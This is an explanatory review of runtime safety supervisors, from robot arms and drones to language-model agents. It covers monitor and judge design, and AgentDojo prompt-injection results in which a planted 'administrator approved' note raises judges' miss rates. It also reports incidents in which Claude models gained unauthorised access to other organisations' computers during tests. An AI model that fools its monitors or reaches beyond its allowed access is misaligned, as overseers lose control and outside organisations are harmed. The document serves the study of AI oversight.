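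The safety controller also cannot detect why somebody is nearby, so a passer-by causes the same stop as a worker reaching for a part. Bajrami and colleagues measured this problem in two working factory cells. They recorded people's movements with a depth camera over several shifts, then replayed the movements against fields of different sizes to count the stops each would have caused. A smaller field causes fewer stops because passers-by enter it less often, but the arm usually has to move more slowly.

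In one cell they proposed reducing the protective distance from 1.744 metres to 1.435. With the reaction time and braking from the example above, this would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 metres per second to 0.96, so the change helps only if it prevents enough stops to make up for the slower speed. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells, but the underlying data are confidential. The camera's learned software only made a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed, so its errors could not directly affect the arm.

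*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding a term to the formula that depends on whether a person or a machine is approaching. A robot arm could then let a delivery vehicle come closer than a person. This should reduce false alarms, but a monitor that mistook a person for a vehicle would miss a hazard.

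### A less cautious filter for robot arms

The standard calculation assumes the person keeps walking towards the arm at full speed. Parma and colleagues built a safety filter that instead uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the two will come while the arm brakes. They tested two versions in simulation for 15,000 seconds each, using recorded human movements. One could move the arm freely out of the way, and the other slowed the arm and kept it near its planned path.

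| | Standard monitoring | Filter with free evasion | Filter that stays near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The version that stayed near the path completed 19 times as many laps as standard monitoring. Free evasion was faster still, but it swung the arm into the operator's workspace, which could itself create a hazard.

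On a real arm that tracked a live person, the path-keeping filter sometimes failed to keep the minimum distance, and at times the arm was still moving towards the person when it was too close. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's movement had changed faster than the filter predicted, and that the arm was already braking or beginning to retreat but could not reverse at once. They suggest a larger margin. They do not say how often the filter failed, so we can't compare the risk with the gain in speed. The standard rule is slower partly because it allows for a person who suddenly walks towards the arm.

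### Drones that crashed after the monitor had acted

SOTER, a programming framework for supervised robots, provides the clearest case of a fallback failing after correct detection. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used the framework to build a drone that patrols a city, with separate supervisors for its route planner, flight controller and battery. The flight monitor checks whether any action by the complex controller could make the drone hit an obstacle within two control periods. If so, the fallback controller takes over until the drone is well clear.

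On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the complex controller alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback controller alone and 14 seconds with the supervisor switching between the two.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. A fallback controller took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The complex controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. However, the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had detected the danger and switched to the fallback controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough for the drone to recover.

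If the crashes are counted separately from the 109 successes, as the description suggests, the supervisor averted only 76% of 143 dangerous situations. The safety proof was correct, but it assumed that every program would run on schedule, which the operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs on time, would prevent these crashes, but had not yet tried one.

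The simulated city was also easier than a real one because every obstacle was stationary and mapped in advance, and there was no wind. The researchers also flew a real drone, but their paper has no comparable figures for those flights.

### Learning from takeovers

The microgrid networks described earlier kept training during takeovers, with a penalty for unrecoverable commands. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) had already tested this method in simulations of other machines.

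One test used a small rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles while staying at least 0.2 metres from each. The rover had a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and could brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so at top speed the fallback controller had to take over about 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The fallback controller then stopped the rover, turned it in a clear direction and drove it on until the network could safely resume.

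The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues measured how much the network had learned by running it without a supervisor from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining.

| Result of the unsupervised run | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |

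About 71,000 updates during takeovers reduced the 100 unrecoverable runs to 8, while three million further steps of ordinary training reduced them only to 78. Retraining during takeovers was more efficient because it concentrated on the situations the network handled badly. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the rate may be higher than 8 in 1,000 in unfamiliar surroundings, and even 8 in 1,000 is high enough to justify keeping the supervisor.

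A supervisor that corrects a controller while the controller learns by trial and error is often called a *shield*. Phan and colleagues found that a controller can become dependent on its shield. In a simulated pendulum task, they replaced each unrecoverable command from a neural-network controller with a safe one and trained the controller on the replacement. When they later removed the shield, the controller issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained with a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands issued none. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. Safe behavior under a shield is therefore poor evidence that a controller is safe without one.

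### Learned controllers on physical robots

The pendulum and rover that Nesti and colleagues supervised were physical machines. The rover's network learned by trial and error in simulation, then drove the real rover along a 20-metre corridor. As an obstacle came closer, the supervisor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

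In a typical run the supervisor never had to stop the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the supervisor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the supervisor slowed the rover several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

These are demonstrations and give no failure rate. They also show a gap in the protection at the rover's sides. Nesti and colleagues made the side safety zones small because large ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor only about two metres wide. They reasoned that the network could never command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but its protection at the sides depended on the complex controller's behaviour.

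### Machines that cannot simply stop

If a supervisor switches off the motor of an upright pendulum, the pendulum falls, so the fallback controller has to start in time and keep balancing it. Nesti and colleagues ran their fallback on a real-time operating system, isolated from the neural network, the remedy Desai and colleagues proposed for their drone. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose balance under the network's control, and the fallback controller recovered it.

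Phan and colleagues studied a harder case, an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The fallback controller can only switch the pump off and cannot remove insulin already given, so the monitor must act before an overdose. It simulates the patient with the pump off and checks that blood glucose would never fall below 4 millimoles per litre.

The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Working alone, the network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the simulated patient followed simple, predictable equations and ate no meals. The rule also covered only low blood glucose, although high glucose is harmful. Switching off the pump does not lower high glucose, so a fallback that stayed in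 charge too long could harm the patient without breaking the rule.

A flying drone cannot safely switch off its motors either. If they stop at a height of 30 metres while the drone is flying horizontally at 10 metres per second, it hits the ground about two and a half seconds later, some 25 metres further on, at more than 24 metres per second (ignoring air resistance). In SOTER, the battery supervisor therefore reserves enough charge to land. If landing takes 10% of the battery and the worst possible commands could use another 2% before the supervisor can act, the supervisor has to take over at 12%. This keeps the drone from falling, but even a controlled landing can injure somebody underneath. A drone over a crowd needs a clear place to land within reach, and finding one may require the kind of learned vision system that the supervisor was meant to do without.

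A two-legged robot in mid-stride may need to take another step before it can stop. In a standard simplified model, the robot is a weight at a constant height *h* on a leg that weighs nothing. If the weight is moving at speed *v*, the robot can come to rest over its next foot only if that foot lands a distance

*v* × √(*h* / *g*)

ahead of the weight, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a weight 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 metre per second, this is about 30 centimetres. If the weight is directly above the standing foot, the next foot must land 30 centimetres from it. If the robot waits 0.2 seconds, the distance from the standing foot nearly doubles, and it keeps growing exponentially until no step is long enough. The recoverable set therefore depends on how far and how fast the robot can step.

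A monitor could check this formula with little computation, but taking the step is much harder. The fallback controller needs power, working joints and firm ground in the right place, and it must move the leg without hitting anybody. Verifying all of that may be nearly as hard as verifying the walking program. The fallback may therefore be a weaker part of such a robot's supervisor than the monitor.

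The rules for factory arms do not solve this problem. ISO's 2025 robot standard does not cover flying robots, places open to the public, or the movement hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms. Its separation distance is based on the assumption that the danger ends when the machine stops. A 1.7-metre-tall walking robot that loses power can fall on anyone within about 1.7 metres, so a safe distance would have to be at least the robot's height plus the distance a person could walk towards it while it fell.

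## Does the approach work for software agents built on language models?

A software agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads a request and proposes an action, such as sending an email or running a program. Separate software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The model is the complex controller, and a supervisor can check each proposed action before the software carries it out.

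Supervising a software agent is easier than supervising a car in two ways. Most software agents can wait while a monitor checks an action, which a moving car cannot do. The monitor also receives the exact action, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, whereas a car's monitor relies on noisy sensors. But the supervisor of a car or aircraft gets most of its guarantee from physics, and an agent's supervisor often has no substitute for that.

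### What physics provides

| What the safety proof uses | F-16 near the ground | Assistant with access to email and a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A model of what happens next | Equations of flight | Arithmetic predicts the bank balance, but nothing comparable predicts how people will respond to an email |
| A safe set that the monitor can measure | Height above mapped terrain | The monitor can add up payments, but cannot measure whether a message gives away a secret |
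| A fallback that restores safety | Roll upright and pull up | Refuse the action, which prevents new harm but does not undo earlier harm |
| A limit on what one action can do | The jet's path can change only so much before the next check | One command can send a file to thousands of people or start another program |

The last row shows the biggest difference. A car's monitor can allow for the worst possible command because physics limits what that command can do. An agent with full control of a computer might erase everything on it, so a monitor that allowed for every possible command would never let the agent act. It has to inspect each proposed action instead. Engineers can also limit what a command can do by restricting the agent's tools. For example, a payment tool can reject any single payment over £50, whatever the model proposes.

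### When refusing is enough

Refusing an action is often a usable fallback, because much of what an agent works on doesn't change when the agent does nothing. Suppose an assistant may spend £500 a day and has spent £450. If the monitor refuses a £100 payment, the total stays at £450. A car's recoverable set is smaller than its safe set because the car keeps rolling after its throttle closes. Refusing a payment stops the spending immediately, so for a spending cap the two sets are the same and the monitor needs no safety margin.

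Refusal is not enough when the harm comes from leaving something undone:

- *The agent is partway through a job.* It may have deleted the old copy of a customer database and be about to write the new one. Refusing the second step leaves the company with no database.
- *Something outside the agent has a deadline.* A bill falls due or a server overheats whether or not the agent acts.
- *An earlier action is still having effects.* Refusing the next email does not recall the last one, and it does not stop a program that the agent has already started on another computer.

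In the database example, the monitor should have acted at the first step. It could have refused the deletion until the new copy existed, just as a car's supervisor brakes while there is still room to stop. Tasks with deadlines are harder to supervise, because the supervisor needs a fallback controller that can pay the bill or cool the server itself.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies monitors that must decide on each action before it happens and cannot take it back afterwards. The main example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

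1. Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
3. After the user withdraws permission, send nothing more.

The second and third rules need only simple records. For the transfer cap, the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is £500 and Bob has already received £450, it allows another £50 but refuses £100. For withdrawn permission, it needs a single bit recording whether permission has been withdrawn. The monitor can enforce both rules without any knowledge of the language model. If its clock is trustworthy and its records are complete, it will never miss a violation or raise a false alarm. However, it enforces only what the rules state. An assistant could send £500 to each of 100 recipients, spending £50,000, without breaking the transfer cap. Preventing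 this would require a separate cap on the total.

Ray's first theorem assumes that the monitor gets a correct answer to every yes-or-no question its rules depend on. Under that assumption, the monitor can enforce a rule without ever interfering with a well-behaved agent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to recognise which traces are still acceptable. This general limit is close to Schneider's limit for monitors that can only stop a program. Letting the monitor replace a bad action with a different one does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules, though it may make the interventions less disruptive.

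One rule beyond the limit is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's monitor has to allow or refuse the payment before then. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to send one.

Engineers would also like to check, before using a set of rules, whether the rules could ever block anything, since a rule written incorrectly might never apply. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. If the counters only go up, each is compared only with fixed limits, and the rules meet a few further restrictions, a program can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. Rules for transfer caps and withdrawn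 permissions both meet these restrictions, and checking a single action against such rules is fast.

### Rules that depend on meaning

The first rule is different because no simple calculation shows whether an email contains personal information. The monitor has to rely on a *judge*, usually another language model, which scores the email and can be wrong. Engineers choose the score above which the monitor blocks the email, and a lower threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms.

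Ray's second theorem applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to this choice. For a single decision and a given miss rate, the information available to the monitor alone determines the lowest possible false-alarm rate. Combining several judges that use the same information, or processing it further, cannot achieve a lower rate.

Seeing the context of an action can help a judge a great deal. Ray took the final action from each of 123 tasks and made two versions, identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted text in the other. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. With the context included, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version as riskier 56% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so 97% of the time.

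Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, 1 in 100 would break the rule, and the judge misses 5% of these violations. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39%.

Conformal calibration, described earlier as a way to limit false alarms, can instead limit misses. Engineers collect known violations and set the judge's threshold to catch nearly all of them. Ray proves that this keeps the average miss rate below the chosen limit if later violations resemble the collected ones. Engineers can keep the chance of any miss in a ten-step task below 5% by setting the limit for each step at 0.5%. They then need at least 199 known violations, because *n* examples cannot support a limit below 1 in *n* + 1. Calibrating on recordings of whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by ten, but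 later tasks must then resemble the recorded ones.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a monitor can satisfy it by blocking everything. Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a standard test of whether planted text can hijack an agent. The instructions were 97 ordinary requests and 35 attacker's goals. Depending on the judge, a random attack goal scored as riskier than a random ordinary request 66% to 86% of the time.

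With the miss limit at 5%, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration used half of the 35 attack goals, and 18 examples cannot support a limit below 1 in 19, or 5.3%. With the limit at 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

Calibration is also valid only if nobody doctors the text the judge reads. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the action, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If doctored text can add 20 points to the miss rate at each of ten steps, Ray's upper bound on the chance of a miss reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The transfer cap does not have this weakness, because its monitor reads only the recipient, the amount and the date.

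### When blocking changes what the agent does next

When a monitor refuses an agent's action, the agent may give up, choose a harmless alternative or try the same thing in another way. Records of the agent working without a monitor don't show which it will do.

Ray proves this with two imaginary assistants, A and B. Each takes two actions, and the judge's score doesn't help distinguish good actions from bad. For both assistants, the first action breaks the rule 10% of the time. The second is always harmless if the monitor allows the first, but if the monitor blocks the first, B's second action breaks the rule 10% of the time while A's is still harmless. A monitor that must never miss a violation therefore has to block A's first action and both of B's. On average, it makes 0.9 needless blocks per task for A and 1.8 for B. Without a monitor, the two assistants behave identically, so no analysis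 of unsupervised runs could predict the difference.

If engineers have a complete model of how the agent responds to refusals, they can calculate the best trade-off. Ray did this for a small model in which the agent may retry once and the allowed risk of a violation is 5%. The average cost was 0.55 for a monitor that used the full history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. Nobody has a complete model of a real language-model agent, so engineers have to test the agent with the monitor switched on.

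Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks without a monitor, and again with each of two monitors:

| | No monitor | Monitor with 3-billion-parameter judge | Monitor with 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| User tasks completed | 25% | 18% | 24% |

The first monitor prevented most attacks by blocking most actions. The second interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the first monitor and 5 only with it, while 29 succeeded only without the second monitor and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that the monitors caused some attacks by changing what the agent did later, but if the agent's responses vary between runs, that variation could account for some of these cases.

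These agents and judges were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to current products. The argument about A and B doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### Rule-based guards in practice

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which users write rules for agents. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider. Making the model reconsider gives little protection if the model is at fault, because it returns the decision to the complex controller. The checks take only milliseconds.

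In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, but inspection showed that the agent's programs in those categories did not contain the requested flaws. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, but only 3 of 25 in the category of programs that leak information indirectly. Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

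In another test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The rule about pouring lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. Such a list makes false alarms more likely than misses. For example, the rule would also stop the robot from filling a vase that nobody had listed.

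These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the programming agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. Those programs still came from the same 25 categories as the ones o1 had seen, so the test does not measure how well rules work against dangers that nobody has listed. For a self-driving car, o1's rules prevented traffic violations in 5 of 8 scenarios, while rules from an earlier project had prevented them in all 8.

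Many of the rules also have to recognise a danger from the text of a program. A rule can detect file deletion by searching for a particular delete command, but a program can delete a file in other ways. A monitor in the operating system could check the deletion itself, however the program requested it, but it still could not determine whether the user wanted the file.

### Proving that an action is safe

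A more ambitious proposal is to let powerful AI act only through a *gatekeeper* that requires mathematical evidence of safety. David Dalrymple and colleagues described the underlying idea in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". The gatekeeper would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. The AI could use any method to search for a plan and a proof, and a small, trusted program would check the proof, as with proof-carrying code.

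The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. In the original description, ARIA hoped to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The main objection is that nobody can write the model and the specification. Engineers can describe a power grid by its voltages and currents. For an assistant that advises a government, they would need a model of how people will act on the advice and a definition of harm that covers the results. An error in either would make a valid proof misleading, as a braking rule for dry roads would be in the rain. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit world models, accept that in open-ended environments the link between sensor data and a model's concepts is often incomplete. They advise engineers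 not to treat such a model as unquestionably true.

Supporters of the programme have several answers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, lists uses that could benefit from such guarantees, including balancing a power grid, managing a supply chain and designing a clinical trial. Each would need a model of only one part of the world. The models would not have to be exact, because they could include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign a probability. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so nobody would have to define a good outcome in full. AI could help people write the models and search them for hidden assumptions, and a runtime monitor would check whether new observations still fitted the model.

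These answers are convincing for a power grid, where people already have good models and know which failures they want to prevent. They are much weaker for a general assistant. A monitor can check observations against a model only for quantities the model includes, and AI help with writing a specification does not settle what the specification should forbid. Ammann acknowledges part of the problem, noting that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully.

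The programme has since moved away from building a gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models were improving so fast that he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects were to run to completion. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

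In explaining the change of direction, Ammann writes that international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA adds that the programme had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it. None of the stated reasons is that the mathematics failed. The main objection remains untested, because the programme is no longer trying to show that a gatekeeper can supervise general-purpose AI.

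Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of the new tools. A firewall is a much more familiar kind of supervisor that applies a rule about which connections a computer may make.

### How far monitoring supports a developer's safety claims

AI companies already monitor their own agents and cite this as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company's safeguards include automated scans of what models have done, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company now rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

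Unlike a Simplex proof, the argument for that rating relies on claims about the controller's abilities and aims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. If such pervasive misalignment went undetected, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would be enough. Much of this argument also has to be made again for each new model, which is not true of a Simplex proof.

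METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train models with the right aims. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

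Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. Their judgement about monitoring is consistent with METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which reviewers thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was. If the risk is low mainly because the models lack ability, each more capable model weakens the argument for low risk unless the safeguards also improve.

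Four incidents disclosed by Anthropic show how monitoring can fall short even when the model conceals nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the real internet.

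Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed some relevant records, and the company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

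Scanning records afterwards can reveal such an intrusion but cannot prevent it. A separate device that blocked every connection from the test environment to the outside should have stopped all four, without anyone having to judge what the models were trying to do. Somebody would still have had to check that the device was in place and working, because the testers had wrongly believed that their environment was isolated.
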